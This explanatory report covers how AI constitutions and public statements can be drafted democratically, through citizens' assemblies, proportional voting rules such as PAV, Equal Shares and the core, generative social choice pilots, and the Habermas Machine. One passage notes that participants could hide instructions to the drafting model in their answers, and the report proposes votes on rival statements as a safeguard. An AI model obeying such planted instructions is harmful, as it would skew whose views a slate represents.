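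### Who writes the documents now

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that explains the company's reasoning. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why Anthropic wants them to behave in certain ways. The listed authors include Anthropic employees and several Claude models, and external reviewers are thanked. Outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy also helped, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. The document ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of businesses that build on Claude, and those businesses' instructions above users' (*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*).

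Any OpenAI employee may propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes public feedback as one of several sources of changes, and the company says it is still investing in collective alignment.

Google relies more on policies and internal procedures. In 2024 it published guidelines for its chatbot Gemini, which it wanted to be "maximally helpful" without causing real-world harm or offence (Axios, *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot*, 2024). In its report on responsible AI, Google (2026) says that it collects user feedback and watches social media for problems, and that internal review bodies approve new models.

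In these accounts, all three companies consult outsiders but keep the final decision, so public input is not binding. A Lawfare analysis of Claude's constitution left open whether outside examiners would ever have real authority to amend it.

Publishing a constitution still gives the public some influence. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) argued that it lets people tell intended behaviour from mistakes, hold a company to account and choose between AI systems. Carlsmith, who is a lead author of Claude's constitution, spoke at Yale Law School in a personal capacity. Publication only works this way if people can understand the document. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues that if Anthropic thought its constitution inaccessible to the public, it should also have written a simpler version, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval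 Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

### Citizens' assemblies or expert drafters

In a citizens' assembly, organizers draw ordinary people by lot, give them time to hear experts and discuss the question, and ask them for recommendations. This deliberation addresses a weakness that both project teams acknowledged. Polis participants voted on statements without discussing them, and OpenAI's participants judged each request without weighing one principle against another. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, similarly argues that polls on AI regulation show only broadly what people would support.

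The other main argument is independence. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and answers to neither AI companies nor national governments. Their paper is about how fast companies should develop AI, not how chatbots should behave. They compare the race to develop AI to a hunt in which everyone does best by cooperating, but each hunter gives up if they expect the others to. In their view, companies and governments would slow down together if they trusted one another to do so. Evaluators engaged by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds can't create that trust, so Landemore and Tang want a witness that all sides find credible. The same reasoning applies to a constitution, since a company that selects the participants, the questions and the proposals it adopts can't easily show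 that the public decided anything.

If organizers draw an assembly of 100 people at random, a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 37% chance of having no member present. The choice of experts and agenda can also influence the outcome as much as seed statements can. Some researchers propose enlarging the discussion with AI delegates that deliberate on people's behalf.

One argument for having experts draft a constitution is that they can make it coherent. Carlsmith says that writing a constitution forces a company to look at a model's whole character at once and notice tensions between its commitments. No editor did this for the public constitution, in which one principle favours the response most likely to go along with questions "without filter", while others prohibit helping with unlawful acts or self-harm. Experts may also know about risks that participants cannot see in a single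 request, and they can work quickly. OpenAI aims to keep the Model Spec at most about three months ahead of its models' behaviour, which would leave little time to convene an assembly for each revision.

Expertise does not settle what people should be willing to give up. OpenAI itself argues that intelligence alone cannot determine which trade-offs to make between values. Its decision on tailored political content required knowledge of how such content spreads, but also a judgment about how much freedom to give up to prevent manipulation. An assembly could make that judgment after hearing the evidence, and the company's experts could then write the rule. For this to differ from a survey, the company would have to commit beforehand to following the result, or at least to explaining publicly why it did not.

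## Choosing a few statements that represent a whole population

Anthropic's public constitution kept only statements that both groups of participants supported, so it left out much of what divided them. A summary of public opinion should instead be a short list in which people who disagree can each find their own view, with more statements for common views than for rare ones. Social choice theorists treat choosing this list as a committee election. The statements are the candidates, each person approves some of them, and an aggregation rule picks a fixed number.

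### Five seats for ten voters

Suppose ten voters elect a committee of five. Six approve candidates A1 to A5, and the other four approve B1 to B5. If the candidates with the most approvals win, the A candidates take all five seats, because each has six approvals and each B candidate has four. The B voters get no seats, although they are 40% of the electorate. With ten voters and five seats, any two voters who agree could fairly claim one seat, so the four B voters could claim two.

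Justified representation, an axiom from 2017, makes part of this claim precise. With $n$ voters and $k$ seats, a committee violates the axiom if some group of at least $n/k$ voters all approve the same candidate, but none of them approves anyone on the committee. The all-A committee violates it. Committees of four As and one B, or one A and four Bs, both satisfy it, because a voter who approves even one member can't belong to such a group.

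Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895, gives a better result here. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first committee member they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The committee with the most points wins.

| Committee | Points from the six A voters | Points from the four B voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five As | 13.7 | 0 | 13.7 |
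| Four As, one B | 12.5 | 4 | 16.5 |
| Three As, two Bs | 11 | 6 | 17 |
| Two As, three Bs | 9 | 7.3 | 16.3 |

The Method of Equal Shares, from 2020, reaches the same committee by giving each voter a budget of 1 and setting the price of a seat at $n/k$, which is 2 here. A candidate's supporters split the price as evenly as their remaining money allows, and the rule always elects the candidate for whom the largest individual payment is smallest. Each A voter pays 1/3 for the first A and has spent everything after three As. Each B voter then pays 1/2 for each of two Bs. In other elections, voters can have money left when no remaining candidate's supporters have enough to pay for a seat, and another rule then has to fill the remaining seats.

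In 2023, the Polish town of Wieliczka and the Swiss city of Aarau used Equal Shares for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of the public budget. Suppose ten residents have €100,000 to spend. Six want a swimming pool that costs all of it, and four want a playground for €40,000. If the city funds the most popular project, it builds the pool. Under Equal Shares, each resident controls €10,000, so the pool's supporters have only €60,000 and cannot afford it, while the other four can buy the playground. The six keep their money for cheaper projects, but they may reasonably complain that a majority can no longer get a large project it wants.

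### Statements that nobody has written yet

All these rules start from a fixed list of candidates. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) wanted instead to choose from every statement that anyone could write. Their example is the Brexit referendum, where the ballot did not offer an intermediate arrangement, even though one might have had more support.

Nobody can vote on an unlimited number of statements, so a language model does two jobs, which the researchers call queries:

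- The discriminative query takes a person and a statement, and predicts how highly the person would rate the statement, based on what they have written about the topic.
- The generative query takes a group of people and a number $r$, and returns the statement whose $r$-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If $r$ is the size of the whole group, the model looks for something that even the least satisfied member can accept. If $r$ is 1, it can delight one person and ignore everyone else.

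Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, so each should represent 20. The procedure first selects the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 people is greatest. It assigns this statement to the 20 people who like it most and sets them aside. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people until everyone has a statement.

Fish and colleagues proved that the resulting slate satisfies balanced justified representation. A slate of $k$ statements meets this axiom if we can assign each of the $n$ people to one statement, with equal numbers per statement give or take one for rounding, so that no group of at least $n/k$ people has reason to object. A group has reason to object if, for some rating $\theta$, all its members would rate another statement, on the slate or not, at least $\theta$ but rate their assigned statements below $\theta$.

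To see why the procedure works, suppose that 20 people have such a complaint, with $\theta$ equal to 5. Just before the procedure first set aside one of them, all 20 were still waiting, so some statement had a 20th-best rating of at least 5. The generative query returned the statement with the highest 20th-best rating, and the procedure assigned it to the 20 people who rated it highest, so they all gave it 5 or more. At least one of the people assigned this statement belonged to the complaining group, so the complaint was false.

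Requiring equal shares makes the axiom much stronger than ordinary justified representation. In the election with ten voters, each committee member now represents two people. If the committee has one A and four Bs, at least four A voters are matched to Bs they do not approve, and they would all prefer A2. Only committees with three As and two Bs satisfy the axiom.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) called this the only method so far with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation, but those guarantees assume that the language model answers both queries perfectly.

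The procedure also assumes that the model can read everyone's views at once. If each generative query can cover only slightly fewer than $n/k$ people, no procedure can guarantee even ordinary justified representation. Even if each query can cover an eighth of the population, the number of queries needed may grow exponentially. The proofs use artificial populations in which every small group has a statement that its members like and everyone else dislikes. Real opinions probably have more structure. If their VC dimension $d$ is finite, the procedure can use random samples of about $k^4(d+\log(k/\delta))$ people, up to a constant factor, and fail with probability at most $\delta$. The sample size does not depend on the size of the population, so a national survey would need no larger prompts than a city survey.

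### Two pilots

As part of an OpenAI grant programme, Fish and colleagues tested the method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. In November 2023 they surveyed 100 US residents from the online platform Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and race. The participants read some background and example scenarios, answered four questions in their own words, and rated six example statements. The procedure turned their answers into a slate of five statements, each containing the rule its supporters considered most important for personalization, a reason for it, and an example.

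The researchers then showed the slate to another 100 US residents and used their ratings to match 20 of them to each statement. Of the 100, 75 said their assigned statement captured their opinion "perfectly", and 18 said "mostly". But the researchers matched people after seeing their ratings, and someone who agrees with all five statements feels represented by any of them, so the result could partly reflect broad agreement about chatbots.

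A later pilot on abortion policy was a harder test because people disagree more about it. Three of the five statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but said it should be legal in cases of special hardship. This mix roughly matches a 2024 poll in which 63% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases. In a fresh sample of 100 people, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated their assigned statement 5.31 on average, compared with 2.74 for all the statements they saw, so they were not just agreeing with everything.

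People also rated a second slate as a baseline, and it did almost as well. Seventy-eight people gave it one of the top two ratings, and its average rating was 5.15. The generated slate did better when Fish and colleagues looked for complaints. They took statements from each slate and checked how many people would jointly object to the other slate for lacking them. The largest group objecting to the generated slate had five members, and the largest objecting to the baseline had nine, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. However, they could check only these few statements, and one that nobody had written might have united more people.

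### What happens when the model is wrong

In the abortion pilot, the researchers hid one of each participant's ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the model predict it. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-level scale. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

The generative query was harder. GPT-4o wrote good statements for people who already had similar views, but it struggled to find such people in a larger group. The researchers therefore used clustering to find groups with similar views, asked the model to write a statement for each cluster, and picked the best one according to the predicted ratings.

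Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, calculate how much such errors weaken the guarantee. They allow every predicted rating to be wrong by up to $\beta$ points. A generated statement may have only a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters that the best possible statement would have, and its supporters may rate it up to $\delta$ points below the required level. Because GPT-4o often writes less than the word limit allows, they also assume that its search may cover only statements up to a fraction $\mu$ of the permitted length.

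A modified procedure then still rules out any complaint that meets both of these conditions:

- The group is at least $\frac{1}{\gamma\mu}$ times as large as the axiom normally requires.
- Everyone in it rates their assigned statement more than $2\beta+\delta$ points below the threshold $\theta$ that they all give the alternative.

The prediction error counts twice because the procedure may miss a good statement when the model predicts ratings that are $\beta$ too low, and then assign people a worse one when the predictions are $\beta$ too high. The researchers proved that, in general, no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than $2\beta+\delta$.

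Suppose $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both 1 on the scale from 0 to 6, $\gamma$ is 0.8, and the word limit causes no error. A group that would normally need 20 members now needs 25, and its members must be more than 3 points short of the threshold. This guarantee is already weak, and $\beta$ has to cover the worst prediction for any person and any statement. An average error of 0.93 can include a few errors of 4 or 5 points, which would leave almost no guarantee. But in simulations with random errors, the procedures did much better than the worst case.

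Boehmer and colleagues also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would make the opinions look equally common. Under the word limit, the majority opinion gets nine tenths of the words.

The researchers tested their system on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with alternatives, including a single prompt that gave GPT-4o all the texts and asked for a proportional summary. For each dataset, they drew 100 statements from those their system had generated and checked how many would give some group a valid complaint against each slate. Between 5% and 19% did so for the system's slates, compared with 13% to 65% for the single-prompt summaries. GPT-4o also produced the ratings behind these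 figures, using a different prompt, because the researchers could not ask the original writers. The test therefore supports the procedure over a single prompt, but doesn't show whether people would agree with the ratings.

### The core, and why it was hard to reach

The core is a more demanding standard for committees. A group $S$ can object to a committee $W$ by proposing a set of candidates $T$ if two things hold:

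$$|S|\ \ge\ \frac{n}{k}\,|T|,\qquad\text{and every member of }S\text{ approves more candidates in }T\text{ than in }W.$$

The first condition means that the group is large enough to claim that many seats. A committee is in the core if no group can object. Members of an objecting group don't all have to approve the same candidates, so the core protects loose alliances that justified representation doesn't cover.

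PAV can fail this test with only three voters. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) gives an example with 18 seats. Two voters approve the same ten candidates, and each also approves one candidate that nobody else likes. The third voter approves eight others. PAV elects the ten shared candidates and the third voter's eight. But the first two voters are two thirds of the electorate, so they can claim 12 seats. They could use these to elect the ten shared candidates and both of their extra ones, which would give each of them 11 approved members instead of 10.

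It isn't obvious that their objection should succeed, because the third voter has only eight approved members, fewer than either of the other two, and would lose some of them. PAV accounts for how satisfied each voter already is, while the core gives every group the seats its size entitles it to, even if its members gain little from them.

Haris Aziz, Markus Brill and colleagues introduced the core to these elections in 2017, and whether every election has a core committee became the central open question in this area. Satisfying one objecting group may give another a reason to object, much as in a Condorcet cycle, so it was possible that some elections had no core committee. Every established rule was known to choose a committee outside the core in some elections. By 2025 researchers had proved that a core committee exists if there are at most eight seats or at most 15 candidates. In May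 2026 Becker, Greger and Peters proved the same for elections with at most seven different ballots, with the help of a computer search that found 54,985 difficult cases for seven voters.

In September 2026, the same three researchers settled the question by proving that the core is never empty (Becker, Greger and Peters 2026, *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*).

### Payments that rule out every objection

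The proof gives each voter a budget of 1 and sets the price of a seat at $q=n/k$, as Equal Shares does. A committee is in the core if the voters can divide their budgets so that these conditions hold:

- Voters pay only for committee members they approve, and keep the rest as a reserve.
- No voter pays any one member more than the voter keeps in reserve.
- The supporters of each losing candidate together have less than $q$ in reserve.
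- No committee member receives more than $q$.

Suppose a group $S$ of voters still wants to replace the committee with a set $T$, because each of them approves more candidates in $T$ than in the committee. Suppose also that each voter in $S$ pays the same as before for any current member who is also in $T$, and pays their full reserve for every new candidate they approve. For each approved member a voter loses, they gain an approved new candidate, for whom they pay at least as much. They also pay their reserve for at least one more new candidate. Each voter therefore pays at least 1 in total, and the group pays at least $|S|$. But no candidate in $T$ receives more than $q$, and the new ones receive less, so the total is below $q|T|$. Hence $|S| < q|T|$, which means the group is too small to claim $|T|$ seats.

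Equal Shares meets all of these conditions except the one requiring a reserve, because voters may spend everything. Under PAV, a voter who approves $u$ members of the winning committee can pay each of them $1/(u+1)$ and keep the same amount in reserve. The committee then meets every condition except the limit of $q$ per member.

In the example with 18 seats, $q$ is 1/6. Under PAV, the first two voters each pay 1/11 to each of their ten shared candidates, so each of these candidates receives 2/11, which is more than $q$. Changing the payments does not help. The ten candidates may receive at most 10/6 in total, so the two voters have at least 1/3 left over, and one of them has at least 1/6. That voter can pay for the extra candidate they approve.

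All the conditions hold if one of the third voter's candidates on the committee is replaced with the first voter's extra one. The first voter can then pay 0.08 to each shared candidate and 0.1 to the extra one, and keep 0.1. The second pays 0.085 to each shared candidate and keeps 0.15. The third pays an eighth of the budget to each of seven members and keeps the remaining eighth in reserve.

### The harmonic entropy rule

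Becker and colleagues looked for a rule that would find such committees in every election. They started from the reason PAV keeps the reserves of losing candidates' supporters small. Adding a losing candidate to a committee raises each supporter's PAV points by exactly that supporter's reserve, $1/(u+1)$. If the supporters had $q$ or more in reserve, adding the candidate would gain at least $q$ points. The committee would then have $k+1$ members, one too many. Removing a member loses at most $n/(k+1)$ points on average, so at least one member can be removed for a loss no larger than that. Since $n/(k+1)$ is smaller than $q = n/k$, the swap would increase the total, which is impossible if the committee already had the most points.

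To keep this argument while limiting what each member receives, the researchers needed a score for unequal payments. Their score, harmonic entropy, equals a voter's PAV points when the voter splits the budget equally and is lower when the split is unequal. When a new approved candidate joins and the voter funds that candidate by trimming the largest parts of the budget to a common level, the score rises by exactly the voter's reserve. The researchers call this trimming the Robin Hood operator.

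These two properties determine the score. Suppose a voter keeps 1/2 and pays 1/3 and 1/6 to two members. After the voter pays for three more candidates by trimming, the budget consists of six equal parts, which score $1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\frac15$. The reserves before the three payments were 1/2, 5/18 and 5/24. Subtracting them from the six-part score gives about 1.30 for the original split, compared with 1.5 for three equal parts.

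For each committee, the harmonic entropy rule finds the payments with the highest total score, subject to all the conditions except the one about losing candidates. It elects the committee with the highest such total. The missing condition then follows from a swap:

1. Suppose the supporters of a losing candidate have at least $q$ in reserve. They fund the candidate by trimming, and the total score rises by at least $q$. If the newcomer would receive more than $q$, the voters use a mixture of their old and new payments, which still achieves this gain.
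2. The committee now has $k+1$ members. The voters spend their reserves on the members they approve, as far as the limit of $q$ allows. They have only $n$ to spend between them, so the member who receives least gets at most $n/(k+1)$.
3. That member leaves, and the supporters keep what they had paid as their new reserves. The total score falls by at most $n/(k+1)$.

The swap would raise the overall score, which is impossible because the elected committee already had the highest score. So no losing candidate can have supporters with that much in reserve, and the committee is in the core.

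The argument holds as long as no single swap raises the score by much, so a polynomial-time algorithm can find a core committee. It starts with any committee and makes swaps that each raise the score by at least a fixed amount, until no such swap remains. The score has an upper limit, so the algorithm soon stops. Finding the committee with the highest score is NP-hard, but the algorithm doesn't have to find that committee.

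OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long interactive session. The researchers originally wanted only an approximate result, in which an objecting group has to be larger than its share of the seats would require. The model reached a factor of about 2.065, and they kept prompting it to improve the bound and try other approaches until it found the new rule. They suggested aiming for a stronger property than the core, one that also rules out objections by fractions of voters, which simplified the problem. They then verified the proof and rewrote it for human readers. The main theorem has also passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

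### Slates written by AI

If a language model writes a few hundred statements and people mark the ones they approve, the new algorithm can choose a slate that is in the core. The organizers can publish the payments with the slate. Checking a slate directly for possible objections is computationally hard, but anyone can check the payments by adding them up, without trusting the model or the organizers.

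This would fit a safeguard that Fish and colleagues recommend for important decisions. Participants could hide instructions to the model in their answers, and the model may be biased against some views, so the researchers suggest letting people vote on both the finished slate and statements by other participants. The slate would be adopted only if none of those statements gave a large enough group a valid complaint.

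A core slate still exists when the supply of statements is unlimited. Two statements that exactly the same people approve are interchangeable, so for 100 people there are at most $2^{100}$ types of statement, and the theorem applies to these. But the algorithm is no longer practical, because it has to try every losing candidate, and $2^{100}$ is more than a million trillion trillion. It would need a new kind of generative query that finds the statement whose supporters have the most money in reserve.

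Paraphrases raise a different problem. Researchers knew before 2026 that PAV selects a core committee if every candidate has at least $k$ copies, and a language model can easily supply these by paraphrasing. But three paraphrases of one opinion count as three successes under the core for the people who hold it, even though a reader of the slate learns nothing from the second and third.

Balanced justified representation avoids this by assigning one statement to represent each person. The two standards can lead to different slates. Suppose a slate of two statements has to represent two people. Each person has a precise statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and there are also two vague statements that both rate 2. The vague pair is better if each person's ratings are added, with a total of 4 each instead of 3, but the precise pair is better if only one statement represents each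 person, with a rating of 3 each instead of 2. Fish and colleagues prefer the precise pair, because readers learn little about what people think from a slate of vague, inoffensive statements.

The core theorem covers only yes-or-no approvals. If people give ratings and one statement represents each person, there may be no slate that every large enough group accepts. Suppose three statements have to represent six people, two each, and the first three people rate statements P, Q and R like this:

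| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The other three people have the same pattern of ratings for three different statements, and neither trio likes anything the other likes. One trio gets at most one of the three places. Suppose it is the first. If it gets only P, persons 2 and 3 would both prefer Q. If it gets only Q, persons 1 and 3 would prefer R, and if it gets only R, persons 1 and 2 would prefer P. Balanced justified representation can always be satisfied because it allows fewer complaints. Persons 2 and 3 can demand Q only if both rate it at or above some level and both rate their current statements below that level. If person 2 is represented by P, which she rates 1, no such level exists, because person 3 rates Q no higher than 1.

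## The Habermas Machine: one group statement written and chosen by AI

A slate lets people who disagree each keep a statement of their own, but a jury or the parties to a contract have to agree on a single text. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI system that writes such texts, and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach agreement through free and rational discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on the system with 5,734 UK residents. The system works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes wording that everyone might accept.

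### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members, who consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements based on the opinions.
3. A second, smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the drafts.
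4. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member writes a criticism of the chosen statement. The program uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members rank those too.

The second model is a reward model, trained on earlier participants' rankings with the Bradley–Terry method. Unlike a chatbot's usual reward model, it scores each statement separately for each person, and the program keeps only the order of the scores. It then combines these rankings using a voting rule that the designers chose openly and could replace with one that gives minorities more weight.

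A 2022 predecessor used the predicted scores directly. One version maximized the average score, and another considered only the least satisfied member's score. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that using scores this way relies on comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences and may reward exaggeration.

### The Schulze method

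Five people's rankings can form a Condorcet cycle, so there may be no obvious winner even if every prediction is right. The Schulze method resolves cycles by taking indirect victories into account. A path is a chain of majority wins from one option to another, and its strength is the number of votes for the winning side in its weakest win. Option X ranks above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X.

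In the earlier example with eleven raters, the majorities form a cycle in which A beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5.

| Pair | Strongest path in one direction | Strongest path back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B, strength 7 | B→C→A, strength 6 | A above B |
| B and C | B→C, strength 9 | C→A→B, strength 6 | B above C |
| A and C | A→B→C, strength 7 | C→A, strength 6 | A above C |

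A wins, although six of the eleven raters prefer C to A. In a three-way cycle like this one, the rule in effect ignores the narrowest majority. The rule elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, because no other option beats it and so no path leads back to it.

Tessler and colleagues also wanted a rule whose outcome would not be changed by near-copies, since a language model asked for 16 drafts may well write the same idea several times. Suppose it writes two versions of A, and every rater places them next to each other. Each version still beats B by 7 to 4 and loses to C by 6 to 5. Under the Schulze method, the paths between A and the other options are as strong as before, so one of the two versions wins.

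This protection is complete only if no rater ranks another draft between the two versions, and the predicted rankings may not meet that condition. A voting rule also cannot choose a position that is missing from the drafts. The program prevented identical drafts but had no mechanism to make them cover the group's range of views.

### Comparison with human mediators

The researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators were amateurs, but they received training and earned a bonus whenever the group liked their statement best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for its greater length (126 words on average, versus 105). A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better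 at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority view.

A 56% share against amateurs is a modest lead. Tessler and colleagues consider it more important that the machine takes seconds where a person takes several minutes, and that it could serve hundreds of people at once, though they tested it only on groups of up to five.

When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, people's endorsement of the results fell most without the simulated election. The simulated election includes both the predictions and the voting rule, so this test doesn't show that the Schulze method did better than a Borda count would have.

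The criticisms also helped. In three further sets of groups, with a total of 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had another 245 people rank second-round statements written with or without their criticisms. These participants ranked the statements written with the criticisms higher.

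### Did the groups come closer together?

Before and after the discussions, participants rated their agreement with positions such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers defined group agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group split 4 to 1 scores 60 points. The average score rose by 6 to 9 points in the three sets of groups. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the score by 40 points, so the gain is equivalent to one person joining the majority in roughly every fifth discussion. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

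In a control experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements. Their agreement did not change, so reading other people's views was not enough to change it. But they didn't talk to each other either, so the result does not show that the machine works better than a conversation. The effect also may not be specific to AI, because an exploratory analysis found that opinions converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had won, too.

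### What happened to minority views

To check whether the statements ignored outvoted members, Tessler and colleagues used a text embedding, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they drew a line from a plain "no" to a plain "yes", measured where every opinion and group statement fell on it, and estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because minority members criticized first statements that leaned towards the majority.

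This is fair evidence that the machine does not just write down what the majority thinks. However, the measure is rough, since an opinion's place on the line accounts for only about 41% of the variation in how participants rated their own positions. It also can't distinguish a real compromise from a statement that avoids the question, because both fall near the middle. People also moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

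### A virtual citizens' assembly

The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online in groups for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a 2026 review, describes all 5,734 participants in the study as a representative sample, but most came from an online platform.

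Endorsement was about as high as in the other experiments, and group agreement rose again. On some questions, opinion moved in the same direction across the groups:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
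| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence was weaker for the last three. Views on Brexit did not change at all.

Any bias in the language model could have shifted people's opinions, but the researchers found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned to one side and how many members moved that way. With about 125 discussions to analyse, they could have missed a small effect. Every group used the machine, so the assembly also can't show whether ordinary discussion would have produced the same shifts.

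### Agreement through vague wording

A program that searches for the most widely acceptable statement may find one that has very little content. The outside raters judged the machine's statements more informative than the human ones, which is some reassurance for groups of five. Tessler and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that the same method might produce short, bland statements for large groups.

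*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a public website where AI agents write and rank statements for absent users, again with the Schulze method. The study compared ten ways of producing a single statement in ten discussions. Two AI judges rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well each statement represented the users and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The judges rated the Schulze winners the most representative, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 for being actionable. Statements from a single prompt that told a model to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 for being actionable. Replacing the Schulze method with a Bradley–Terry tally of the same rankings changed little, so the voting rule did not cause the vagueness.

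Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be highly representative and highly actionable at once. But while one of the two judges rated the specific statement more representative than an ordinary AI summary in only 26% of its clear verdicts, the other did so in 87%. Making a statement specific may therefore reduce support for it less than the researchers think.

Organizers can also ask a question that vague wording cannot answer. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) found that simulated people were satisfied with policy texts at the earliest possible round. The researchers then switched to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority means less for another.

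For large groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest working in stages. A thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. But a view held by one person at each table might disappear at the first stage, even though 100 people hold it.

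### Predicted votes and unchecked facts

Participants themselves vote only on the few statements that survive the simulated election. If the reward model mispredicts someone's preferences, that person may never see the draft they would have liked best. Tessler and colleagues warn that such models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. These people would then have less influence, even though every predicted ballot counts equally. The researchers suggest two features that the 2024 system lacked: showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them, and asking a clarifying question whenever a prediction is uncertain.

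A larger model does not necessarily make better predictions. The specially trained reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model that the researchers had only prompted for the task. Even with better predictions, people could still write insincere opinions to steer the result, a risk that the researchers say needs more study.

The machine does not check facts either. If all five members believe a false claim about immigration, their statement may repeat it and still win full support. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system is meant for participants who are already informed. The virtual assembly also left out the usual expert testimony. Tessler and colleagues reply that organizers should use the machine only as one part of a larger process, which could include balanced briefings or an AI that answers factual questions.

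### Deliberation without conversation

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes a more basic objection. Participants write twice and evaluate statements twice, always alone, and never have to defend a position to someone who rejects it. On this view the machine collects existing preferences, whereas deliberation is supposed to let people work out together what their preferences should be. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers misread Habermas, who thought that people in a discussion must be open to agreement but not that they must reach it.

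Tessler and colleagues answer that private contributions protect people from social pressure, and that a group statement can record what the members still disagree about. They also intend the statements as proposals that people can reject. These are good replies to the charge that the machine forces a consensus, although the voting rule has no option for "none of these" and always returns a winner, so organizers would need to set a minimum level of endorsement themselves. The replies are weaker on the point about conversation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may not build the trust and empathy that people gain from meeting, and that a policy may later fail without that trust and empathy.

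AI can also support a conversation instead of replacing it. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to one of three conditions. Some reflected on the question with a chatbot that did not steer them, some reflected alone, and some did not reflect. All the groups then deliberated. Discussions after the chatbot sessions scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a standard quality index than those in either other condition, and the benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed. The participants also reported more empathy for people who held other views. The two experiments measured different things, so they don't show which use of AI is better, but an organizer could combine them by letting people talk before the machine drafts a statement.

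### Use outside experiments

Tessler and colleagues suggest trying the machine first in places such as school boards, neighbourhood associations and universities, where a bad statement would do limited harm. They also point to early evidence that a similar tool can improve Community Notes on X.

Public acceptance is uncertain. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites a survey in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to take part in deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The Germans judged the idea without seeing any output, whereas the British participants endorsed their groups' statements knowing that an algorithm had written them. But the British groups' statements had no practical consequences. If a statement could decide where a council builds housing, people would have more reason to ask who trained the model and to write whatever opinion would move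 the statement their way.

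## AI delegates that deliberate on people's behalf

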